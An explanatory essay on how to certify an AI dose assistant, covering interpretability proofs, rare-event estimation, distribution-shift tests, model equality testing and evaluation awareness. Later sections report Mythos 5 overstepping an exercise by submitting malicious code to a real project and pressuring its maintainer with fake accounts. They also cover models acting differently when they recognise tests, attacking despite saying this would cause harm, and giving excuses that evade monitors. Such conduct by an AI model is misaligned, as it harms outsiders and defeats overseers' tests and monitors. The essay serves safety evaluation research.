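Suppose a small network takes one of 400 drugs and one of 200 body weights and outputs a dose. A verifier that knows nothing else has to run it on all 80,000 combinations. Suppose someone then finds that the network stores one number for each drug and one for each body weight, and multiplies the two with a small error. The verifier can now compare the 400 drug numbers with the dosing table and the 200 body-weight numbers with the real body weights, but it also needs a proven limit on the multiplication error.

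### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. Each number is between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists. The team trained 151 one-layer networks from different random starting points. On average, the networks answered 99.92% of all lists correctly.

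The networks use attention to give each number in the list a share of influence on the answer, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its influence by about 3.4. They then copy the numbers to the output in proportion to their influence. In the list 10, 20, 30, 40, the 40 has over 200,000 times the influence of the 30. Lists are harder when they contain other numbers close to the largest. In 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 has only just over half of the total influence.

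Each proof gives a lower limit on a network's accuracy over all 16.8 million lists. The table shows averages over the 151 networks. The last column shows how many numbers the proof still needs from the network because the explanation doesn't account for them.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force: run every list | 140 trillion | 99.92% | 1 billion |
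| Cubic | 34 million | 95.3% | 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 2 million | 70.2% | 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic without regrouping | 2 million | 34.9% | 8,000 |

The cubic proof uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. For the list 12, 5, 40, 7, the verifier checks simpler lists with the same largest number, 40, and the same last number, 7. Each contains either only 40, 7 and 12 or only 40, 7 and 5. If the network answers 40 on all of them, it must also answer 40 on the original list. The work therefore grows with the cube of 64 instead of a higher power.

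The sub-cubic proof treats all numbers well below the largest as one group and assumes that the most harmful of them is present, so it doesn't have to check every combination of three numbers. It also calculates the worst case for different parts of the network separately, which can be far too pessimistic. Suppose the right answer's lead is the sum of two parts, which are 0 and 10 when the largest number is 40, and 10 and 0 when it is 50. The lead is always 10, but the sum of the two separate minimums is 0. Regrouping moves the second part's average for each largest number into the first part before taking the minimums, which gives 10. This step doubled the proven accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

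By using a little understanding of the model's internals, the cubic proof takes about 4 million times fewer operations than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than 5 percentage points lower. But it only shows that the failure rate is at most 4.7%, which is almost 60 times the true average. If 95% confidence is enough, ordinary testing gives a tighter bound. Four mistakes on 5,000 random lists would show, at that confidence level, that the failure rate is at most 0.18%.

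The main obstacle to better short proofs is that small errors nobody can explain add up. A hundred unrelated errors of one unit each, some positive and some negative, usually add up to about 10 units. A proof has to allow for 100 units unless it can show that the errors don't all have the same sign. Gross and colleagues had this problem when they simplified each of the matrices behind the attention step separately. The proven limit on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy bound became worthless. They suspect that many networks have no short explanation of why such errors stay small.

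### Proofs for other small networks

Language models also contain multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), layers of units that apply functions such as ReLU. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied an MLP in a network that adds numbers modulo 59, so 40 + 30 is 11. They found that each unit contributes roughly the area of a thin rectangle under a curve, so the sum over all units approximates the area under the curve, which a formula gives exactly.

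This explanation makes it possible to bound the approximation error for every input by examining each unit once. For the network's four main frequencies, the proven bounds were 48–70% of the average size of the true area, at least ten times the actual errors of 3–5%.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) reports on 100 networks trained to combine two reorderings of five objects. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 pairs. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and is symmetric, so a single run is enough to check every pair. It then uses the real network's weights to limit how far the real scores can differ from the idealised ones. For example, if the right answer leads by 10 points in the idealised network and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 4, the real network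 also gives the right answer.

The verifier took 0.75 seconds per network, compared with 2.20 for brute force. It proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks, but for about half it proved nothing. Many of these turned out to work differently from how the explanation describes. An earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a bound of 0% every time.

A false explanation can't produce a false certificate here, because the verifier measures how far the network departs from the explanation. The explanation can therefore come from an untrusted source, just as Lean can check a proof from an untrusted AI system. A useless bound is only weak evidence against an explanation, since the proof may have been too pessimistic. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) treats compact proofs as a way to grade explanations for accuracy and simplicity.

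### Estimating without proof

An estimate can assume that unexplained errors are unrelated unless there is a reason to think otherwise, instead of allowing for the worst way they could combine. This assumption may be false, so the estimate is not a guarantee, but it can be much closer to the truth than a proven bound.

In May 2026 the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies the theory of AI safety, showed that an estimate based on a network's internals can be more efficient than random sampling. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) uses the weights of a single MLP, drawn at random, to estimate its average output on normally distributed inputs.

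For a single ReLU unit whose input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a formula gives the exact average output, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. An estimate from 10,000 random inputs would typically be off by about 0.006. A network has many connected units, so the method has to track how their values vary together, which it does with cumulants. First-order cumulants are the averages, second-order ones are the variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure how far the distribution is from normal. The method keeps cumulants up to a chosen order *K* and works as follows.

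1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known.
2. Each time the network multiplies by its weights, calculate the new cumulants from the old ones with an exact rule.
3. Each time the network applies ReLU, approximate the function with polynomials and use these to estimate the new cumulants.
4. At the output, read off the first-order cumulants, which are the estimated averages.

The method runs no inputs through the network. To reach the same error, sampling provably needs more operations, by a factor proportional to the network's width (the number of units in each layer). This holds for sufficiently wide networks of fixed depth when the required error is small enough. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLU, so the team tested ReLU networks by experiment.

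With 256 units per layer, the best versions were about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times as efficient for four. With eight hidden layers, they did worse than sampling once *K* reached 4. These comparisons are based on counts of arithmetic operations. In the current code, steps that involve few of those operations take up most of the running time.

The gain is especially useful for rare events. In one experiment, the last layer output 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output was the probability of exceeding 3. With about as much computation as running 5,695 samples takes, the method had a relative error under 30% for probabilities near 2 in a million. That many samples would almost always contain no such events.

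A trained network is harder to analyze because training makes the weights depend on one another. The theorem limits the average error over random choices of weights, so it guarantees nothing for a network that someone selected, let alone one with a planted trigger. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network and found this slightly less efficient than ordinary training, perhaps because the estimates get worse as the weights stop being random. They suggest separating the weights into a structured part and a random part, but finding the structure would probably require a record of the training as well as the weights. The method also needs a formula for the input distribution, and no such formula exists for nurses' questions.

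### Rare outputs of trained transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, had already tried to estimate rare events in small trained models with one, two or four layers. They generated random inputs, such as strings of Spanish or Python tokens, and estimated how often the model would rank a particular token first. They chose tokens that ranked first between once in 100,000 inputs and once in a billion. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs to find the true rates, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

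Two methods used importance sampling. They searched for inputs that made the chosen token more likely, then corrected for how unlikely those inputs were. Another method recorded the model's internal values on random inputs and split each record into two uncorrelated parts. It then combined every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This assumes that the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated values can still be dependent.

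Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by recombination, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling fails if the search finds no input that produces the token, as with a well-hidden trigger. For some programs, the probability of an output is easy to estimate even when no input that produces it can be found. A cryptographic hash function scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input for a chosen output, but treating the output as random gives the right probability. This is why Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods that don't search.

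Many of the methods' raw estimates were exactly zero, which the scoring rule can't handle, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody has those probabilities in practice. They propose a scoring rule that accepts zeros and lets the user choose how heavily to penalise underestimates.

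Their own estimator breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a probability of 1 in a million becomes six steps of 1 in 10. The estimator works on the model's internal values, so its accuracy depends on how well a fitted distribution describes them. It beat recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more, recombination could do better because it tends to overestimate. A safety certificate should count underestimates much more, since an underestimate could lead to a dangerous system being approved.

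All of these experiments concern a single output token and inputs whose tokens are independent of each other. An unsafe dose recommendation usually takes several tokens, and the words in a nurse's question depend on each other.

### Does a probe remove the barrier?

Srivastava, who proved the lower bound on the error of output testing, also offers a theorem about verifiers that can see a model's internals. It uses a probe, a program that reads the internal values and guesses whether a question is in the trigger. The quality of the probe is

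γ = (share of trigger questions it flags) + (share of other questions it leaves alone) − 1.

A probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of question has γ = 0.8, and one that guesses at random has γ = 0, so γ is not the same as accuracy.

The theorem states how many questions are enough to estimate the failure rate in use to within *e*, with a probability of at most η of missing by more:

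18/(γ²*e*²) · ln(12/η).

For γ = 0.8 and *e* = η = 0.05, this is about 62,000 questions from deployment, and the theorem requires the same number of test questions. At the hospital's scale, with *e* = 0.001, each number would be about 154 million.

The theorem uses deployment questions to measure how often the probe raises a flag, but it takes the assistant's failure rates, on the trigger and off it, from judged answers to the test questions. If 1 test question in a million is in the trigger, 62,000 tests have only a 6% chance of including one. A good probe could then establish that 10% of nurses' questions are in the trigger, but nobody would have seen how the assistant answers them. The failure rate in use could be anything from 0 to 10%, and the probe can't narrow that range.

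If a pharmacist also judges answers from deployment, the hospital doesn't need the probe. By Hoeffding's inequality, a plain average of

ln(2/η)/(2*e*²) ≈ 740

judged answers achieves the same precision. The deployment data remove the barrier, and the theorem's route through the probe takes over 80 times as many deployment questions.

The formula that corrects for the probe's mistakes also contains an algebra error. Suppose 10% of questions are in the trigger, the assistant fails on all of them and on no others, and the probe is right 90% of the time. Even with unlimited judged answers from deployment, Srivastava's formula gives a failure rate of 1.2% instead of 10%. A corrected formula would weight the failure rates among flagged and unflagged questions by how common each group is, but the total is then the plain average failure rate, which doesn't depend on the probe.

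A probe can still help the hospital decide which answers to judge. In the same example, it flags 18% of questions, and half of those are in the trigger. A pharmacist who starts with flagged questions encounters the trigger five times as often as one who picks questions at random. But the probe is hard to build, because measuring its accuracy requires examples of the trigger, and a hospital that had these would already know about the fault.

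### Explanations that change with the wording

Ladner and Althoff make a formal case against relying on current explanations of language models. These explanations usually come from the labelled features of an add-on network, such as a sparse autoencoder, so they apply to the model only if the add-on agrees with it. For a sparse autoencoder SAE and a region 𝓗 of internal values, the formal requirement is

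‖*H* − SAE(*H*)‖∞ ≤ δ for every *H* in 𝓗,

where δ is the limit on the reconstruction error. The add-on is faithful if δ is small enough, but the limits that Ladner and Althoff can prove grow in later layers. Attacks also find larger errors there, so the growth is not just a weakness of the verifier.

They also argue that if a model responds the same way to two versions of a sentence, its explanation should stay the same too. In their main example, a request about growing a pathogen activates features about disease. After a small rewording, the strongest features are about workplace culture, and an auditor who relied on them would let the request through.

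The experiment compared the 20 strongest features before and after rewording. The overlap is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. For GPT-2's sparse autoencoder, the worst single-synonym change found left an average overlap of 0.37, or about 11 shared features out of 20. When another model rephrased the whole sentence, the overlap fell to 0.13, or about 5 shared features. Gemma 2 2B was much more stable, with overlaps of 0.78 and 0.54 respectively.

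Training the add-on to be easier to verify cut the proven error limit by about 90% for one layer of GPT-2. Even then, the verifier could guarantee the survival of only two or three of the 20 features under every rewording in the region. Part of this instability may come from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next token after 21% of the single-synonym changes. A faithful explanation should change when the model's behaviour does. The paper therefore shows that today's explanations lack guarantees, but it doesn't prove that a full explanation is impossible.

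A partial explanation can be useful. The cubic proof for the largest of four numbers needed only part of the account of how the network works. Neel Nanda makes a practical version of this argument in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, where he describes how his team at Google DeepMind began to judge its methods by measurable results on safety problems in current models. One of his examples is Anthropic's work on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognises evaluations.

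Gaps in an explanation matter more in a monitor than in a proof. In a proof, whatever the explanation leaves out makes the bound visibly looser. But a monitor that watches for a "pathogen" feature gives no warning when a rewording stops that feature from activating.

A hospital could use such a monitor as an extra alarm alongside its dosing check, but features that change so easily with the wording are too unreliable to be the main safeguard. To claim a catch rate for the monitor, the hospital would have to test it on known unsafe answers, as it would test a judge. The resulting bound would be statistical and wouldn't depend on whether the explanation behind the monitor was right.

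## Checking the assumptions behind a guarantee

Each guarantee depends on assumptions that its proof doesn't establish, so a certifier has to check them separately. The check has four steps.

1. Write down everything the proof uses but doesn't prove.
2. Decide who could test each assumption: anyone who can query the system, only someone with inside access, or nobody.
3. Work out what happens to the guarantee if the assumption is false. Sometimes the bound gets worse by a known amount, and sometimes it no longer tells you anything.
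4. Note what would make the check out of date, such as a software update.

The table fills in this list for the dose assistant. The first six rows apply to a certificate based on 2,995 tests without a failure. The last two apply only if the hospital used a method that needs them.

| Assumption | Who can test it | If it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in use are like the test questions | Outsiders, but only with questions from real use | The bound doesn't cover the new questions |
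| The tests were independent | Outsiders, in part; random drawing makes it true by design | There were fewer real tests than the count suggests |
| The pharmacist notices unsafe answers | Outsiders, by planting known unsafe answers | If half go unnoticed, the limit is 0.2% instead of 0.1% |
| The deployed system is the tested one | Outsiders for large changes; an exact check needs the weights or a cryptographic proof | The certificate describes a different system |
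| The assistant behaves the same when tested | Nobody from outputs alone; inside access helps in part | The failure rate in use could be anything |
| The dosing table's limits are safe | Nobody by testing the assistant; it takes clinical evidence | The bound is true, but patients may still come to harm |
| The output changes no faster than a stated rate | Outsiders can disprove it; proving it takes the weights | The bound covers only the tested points |
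| Rare failures follow the pattern of commoner ones | Outsiders, but only over the range they have observed | The forecast could be wrong by any amount |

Outside tests are better at disproving these assumptions than at proving them. A passed test usually shows only that the assumption is not badly wrong, so the hospital has to subtract the remaining uncertainty from its 0.1% allowance.

### Are the questions the same?

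Suppose 100 of the hospital's 1,000 test questions are about children, and 140 of the first 1,000 questions from nurses are. A two-sample test checks whether one distribution could plausibly have produced both sets. In the simplest version, a computer pools all 2,000 questions, splits them at random into two groups of 1,000 and counts the questions about children in each, repeating this thousands of times. Fewer than 1% of the splits produce a gap of 40 or more, so the mix of questions has probably changed.

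This test detects only differences that somebody thought to count. A more general test is to train a program to tell test questions from real ones and then try it on questions it hasn't seen. If the program is right 55% of the time on equal numbers of each, the total variation distance between the two distributions is about 0.1 or more. But if it does no better than chance, the distributions may still differ in ways it didn't learn to detect. Small distances also take many questions to detect. A distance of 0.0005 corresponds to an accuracy of 50.025%, and by Hoeffding's inequality it takes about 24 million questions to measure even one program's accuracy that closely.

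The hospital may care most about kinds of question that its tests left out. If a reviewer reads 2,995 questions chosen at random from use and finds none of these kinds, the hospital can conclude by the zero-failure rule, with 95% confidence, that they make up at most 0.1% of use. This assumes that the reviewer can recognise such a question on sight.

Even with this result, the assistant might fail on every question of a new kind and use up the whole allowance. A pharmacist could instead judge the answers to the same 2,995 questions. This would take much longer than reading the questions, but if none of the answers were unsafe, the hospital would have a bound on the failure rate in use without any assumption about the test questions.

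### Tests that keep running

The mix of questions can also change after the check. In the early 2000s, Vladimir Vovk and colleagues developed tests of exchangeability that run as data arrive and work like a series of bets.

1. Give each new question a score for how unusual it is.
2. Rank the score among all the scores so far. If the questions are exchangeable, every rank is equally likely, whatever the earlier ranks were.
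3. Start with a capital of 1 and bet against this. For example, double the capital when a question ranks in the top 10%, and multiply it by 8/9 otherwise.
4. Raise an alarm if the capital reaches 20.

The bet is fair when the questions are exchangeable, because each question multiplies the stake by 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1 on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs. If 30% of questions suddenly start ranking in the top 10%, the alarm comes after about 25 questions.

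Small changes take far longer to detect. Suppose a new kind of question makes up 0.1% of use and always ranks in the top 0.1%. Even a bet designed for exactly this change takes about 7,800 questions on average to raise the alarm. The test also loses capital during a long quiet period, so the hospital would do better to restart it every week and accept two or three false alarms a year.

### Guarantees issued only after a test

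In 2022, Ronitt Rubinfeld and Arsen Vasilyan proposed building the check into the guarantee, an approach now called testable learning. Some learning algorithms provably get close to the lowest error possible for a class of simple rules, provided the inputs follow a normal distribution. Rubinfeld and Vasilyan pair such an algorithm with a tester that meets two conditions:

- if the data pass the test, the error guarantee holds with high probability, even if the inputs don't follow a normal distribution;
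- if the inputs do follow a normal distribution, the data pass with high probability.

Without the second condition, a tester could reject everything and never be wrong.

The tester checks only the facts that the proof uses, because no finite sample can establish that an unknown distribution is close to normal in total variation distance. For rules that divide the inputs with a flat boundary, it only needs to check that certain averages, such as the means, variances and correlations, are close to those of a normal distribution. Testing and learning together then take broadly as long as learning without the test. For some other classes of rules, including convex regions, any pair of tester and learner provably takes far longer than learning alone.

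In 2023, Adam Klivans, Konstantinos Stavropoulos and Vasilyan extended the idea to changes in the data between training and use. Their algorithms take labelled training examples and unlabelled inputs from use, and guarantee a low error in use only if the two sets together pass a test. The results cover simple classes of rules, not language models.

The hospital can still copy the design. Suppose its tests show, with 95% joint confidence, that the failure rate is at most 0.05% on adult questions and 0.2% on children's. The overall rate is then at most 0.1% as long as children's questions make up no more than a third of use. The proof depends only on that share of the mix. If 250 of 1,000 real questions concern children, the share is almost certainly below a third and the hospital can issue the certificate. If 400 do, it withholds the certificate. This replaces one large assumption with two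 smaller ones, since the hospital still assumes that children's questions in use resemble those in the tests.

### Is it the same system?

A hospital that uses a model through an API can't see what the provider runs. The provider might compress the weights to save money, or update the model without notice. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) also treat detecting such changes as a two-sample problem, but they compare answers instead of questions.

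The user collects answers to the same prompts from the API and from a trusted reference, such as the published weights of an open model. With a measure of similarity *k*, the distance between the two sources *P* and *Q* is

E[*k*(two answers from *P*)] + E[*k*(two answers from *Q*)] − 2E[*k*(one answer from each)].

The distance between the two sources is zero if they are the same. Suppose the reference answers a dose question with 300 mg 90% of the time and 280 mg otherwise, while the API answers 300 mg 70% of the time and 280 mg otherwise. Let *k* be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. The average of *k* is 0.82 for two reference answers, 0.58 for two API answers, and 0.66 for one of each, so the distance is 0.82 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.66 = 0.08. Shuffling the answers between the two sources shows how often a distance this large would arise by chance.

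Long answers rarely match exactly, so Gao and colleagues count the positions at which two answers have the same token. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, a test based on this count detected compressed or watermarked models 77.4% of the time in the median case. It detected a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers, the mildest change they tried, much less often.

They then tested 31 commercial API connections to four Llama models in summer 2024, at a cost of less than a dollar per test. Eleven differed from the weights Meta had released, whereas about 1.5 false alarms would be expected at the 5% level. Some were further from the released weights than a different model would have been.

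*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the same test to three "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer well-known models. One service's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the official models. According to the paper, a pass should not be treated as a certificate, since the test compares the service with the official model only on the sampled prompts.

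A pass is even weaker evidence when failures are as rare as the hospital requires. Suppose a replacement gives an unsafe answer to 1 question in 500 and otherwise copies the certified assistant. A sample of 250 answers has only a 39% chance of containing at least one unsafe answer, and one odd answer wouldn't fail the test. The API test is good for catching a cheap substitute, but a hospital that wants to rule out a small rise in unsafe answers has to repeat the original 2,995 tests.

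### Proofs that given weights produced an answer

Cryptography can provide a much stronger check. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. With each answer, it supplies a proof that running those weights on the given input produced that answer. The proof encodes the network's arithmetic as a long list of equations, and the verifier checks random combinations of them, much as Freivalds' test does for one matrix product. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, a false claim has a negligible probability of passing.

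The main obstacle is computing time. Haochen Sun, Jason Li and Hongyang Zhang described one such system, zkLLM, in 2024. It took just under 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters, and the proof was smaller than 200 kilobytes. If one proof covers one answer, 10,000 questions a month would keep three or four machines busy around the clock. A nurse can't wait 15 minutes for an answer, so the proofs would have to follow later or cover a random sample of answers.

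These proofs also require whole-number arithmetic, so they apply to a rounded version of the network, and the hospital would have to test that version. The commitment should also cover the assistant's instructions, dosing table and filter.

### Do models recognise tests?

A model could behave differently in a test than in real use if it recognises the test, even with the same weights and the same mix of questions. This requires two separate abilities: telling a test from real use, and acting on the difference.

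Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the first of these in *EvalDetectBench*. They asked 12 models to judge whether each of 746 records of conversations and coding tasks came from a test, as 413 did, or from real use. A model's score is the probability that it rates a random test record as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored highest in its family.

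A score of 0.89 means the two sets of records are at least 0.53 apart in total variation distance, but the hospital would need a distance of about 0.0005. Santos-Grueiro's result, that a system can't behave differently in two settings it can't tell apart, therefore gives almost no protection here.

The scores may not carry over exactly to ordinary use. Li and colleagues took their real records from public sources, which may differ from any provider's traffic. They also asked the models directly, so the scores are closer to an upper limit on what a model would notice unprompted, provided it answers honestly.

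A model that detects a test may not mention it in its output. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. In every one, a simple probe of the internal values separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. Yet at most 6.1% of any model's outputs contained even a weak hint that the prompt might be a test, and the probe's reading barely predicted which outputs did. A verifier who searches the written reasoning for the word "test" would therefore miss most of what the probe detects.

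### Do they act on it?

The evidence on behaviour is more mixed. *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that recognising a safety test can make a model more likely to refuse a harmful request, or more likely to comply on the reasoning that nothing real is at stake. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they mentioned a test. It also cites a finding by Nayan and colleagues that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it vary independently.

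Researchers can also train a model to behave differently in tests and in real use, so that they can study the difference. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams trained models to add type hints, a kind of label in code, more often in tests than in real use. They then removed every detected mention of testing from one model's reasoning. A gap of 7 percentage points between tests and real use remained, and in a smaller model the gap was 65.3 points.

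The most detailed evidence about deployed models comes from an accident in July 2026, during hacking exercises that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, gave Anthropic's model Mythos 5 with internet access switched on. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI found no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

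Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) then ran eight models through 100 simulated exercises in which a similar attack was possible but out of bounds (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

| Model | Runs with an attempt to deliver malicious code to an outsider | Runs in which the model's reasoning stated that tool results were fake |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
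| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Under 10% |

Anthropic's later models look much safer than Mythos 5, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested for alignment (whether they act as intended). Mythos 5 considered this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of the improvement would carry over to real use. For GPT-6 Astra, the tests could instead overstate the failure rate, because a model that believes its surroundings are fake may attack more readily than it would in reality. So even when certifiers find that a model recognises tests, they don't know whether to adjust its measured failure rate up or down.

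Asking the model isn't conclusive either. Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with more and more evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With 16 such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person, yet it attacked in every observed run. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often attacked in situations where they said it would cause harm, although the size of the gap between their answers and their actions depended on how the question was worded. These results come from hacking exercises, so we can infer little from the rates about dose questions. The results are still a good reason not to accept an assistant's statement that it would never exceed a dose limit.

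Mahran argues that a safety case based only on behaviour has to assume that the model is cooperating whenever it claims that the model lacks an ability, such as recognising tests. Probing the model's internals doesn't fully remove this assumption, because a probe can miss a distinction that the model makes in some other way.

A tester can instead make tests harder to recognise. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built simulated coding tasks that the tested models couldn't reliably tell from real ones. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes simulations that estimate how often a new model will misbehave in use, and argues that ordinary test suites may be too narrow for this. OpenAI used more than 54,000 internal coding tasks in one such simulation of GPT-6 Astra, but still lists recognition of tests as a limitation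 of its results. The hospital can make its tests realistic more easily, because it can use nurses' real questions.

### How much should auditors see?

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need access to more than a model's outputs. An auditor who has the weights can search for failures far more efficiently, retrain the model to bring out hidden abilities and examine the values it computes internally. Access to the training records also lets an auditor find out where a problem came from and which tests the developer has already run.

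Developers worry mainly that wider access makes it easier for weights and trade secrets to leak. Wider access also takes up staff time. Casper and colleagues replied that auditors can work without taking the weights away, either on the developer's premises or by sending their code to run on the developer's computers, under legal duties of confidentiality like those of financial auditors.

AISI's investigation supports much of this case. Järviniemi and colleagues had the models' full reasoning, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off, and they describe that reasoning as crucial to understanding the incident. They suspect that training favoured finishing the task over respecting its limits, but lacked the training records that could confirm this. The investigation also shows that some safeguards work in practice, since only a few people at AISI and Anthropic could read the unredacted transcripts.

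Access is also often voluntary. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that this was the first time Anthropic had released a model without sending it to AISI. AISI included Mythos 5.1 in later experiments, but customers were already using it by then.

How much access an auditor needs depends on the claim. With inside access, an auditor can confirm whether the deployed weights are the tested ones and get at least some evidence about whether a model recognises tests. The case for inside access is strong for a claim such as "this model would not sabotage its developer's research", which nobody can check by sampling ordinary use. It is weaker for the hospital's requirement, because an auditor can't learn from the weights whether the questions have changed, whether the pharmacist overlooks mistakes or whether the dosing table is right.

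### Watching real use

Once nurses are using the assistant, the hospital can replace several assumptions with data. Suppose a pharmacist judges a random 3,000 of the month's 10,000 answers and finds none unsafe. The hospital can then be 95% confident that at most 0.1% of that month's answers were unsafe. This holds even if the questions had changed, the provider had switched models or the assistant behaves differently in tests, because the sample comes from actual use. The hospital still has to trust the pharmacist and the dosing table. It must also choose the answers at random after the assistant has given them, so that nothing in a question reveals whether the pharmacist will check the answer.

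A smaller sample can work as an alarm. If the pharmacist checks a random tenth of all answers, each unsafe answer has a 1 in 10 chance of being checked. On average, the assistant has given ten unsafe answers by the time the pharmacist sees one, and after 29 unsafe answers there is a 95% chance that the pharmacist has seen at least one. These numbers are the same for any failure rate and any trigger, but the alarm comes sooner when the failure rate is higher.

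Because the hospital is learning from real use, those unsafe answers have already reached nurses. It can avoid this by starting with a trial in which every answer is checked, and moving to random checks only after 2,995 answers without a failure.

Developers also use what they see in deployment to improve their tests. OpenAI paused internal use of a new model after incidents during long tasks, and turned the failures into tests. It found that better results on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. It also began monitoring whole sequences of actions, because steps that each look permissible can add up to a harmful result.

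An automated monitor is another judge, so its catch rate needs checking too. Järviniemi and colleagues note that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour in a separate incident, because the model's reasoning contained false but plausible excuses for its actions. The hospital can measure its monitor's catch rate by having a pharmacist judge a random sample of the answers the monitor passed.

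Last month's sample also guarantees nothing about next month unless the questions and the assistant stay the same. The hospital could therefore have each certificate expire after a month, or sooner if the running test raises an alarm or the provider announces an update.
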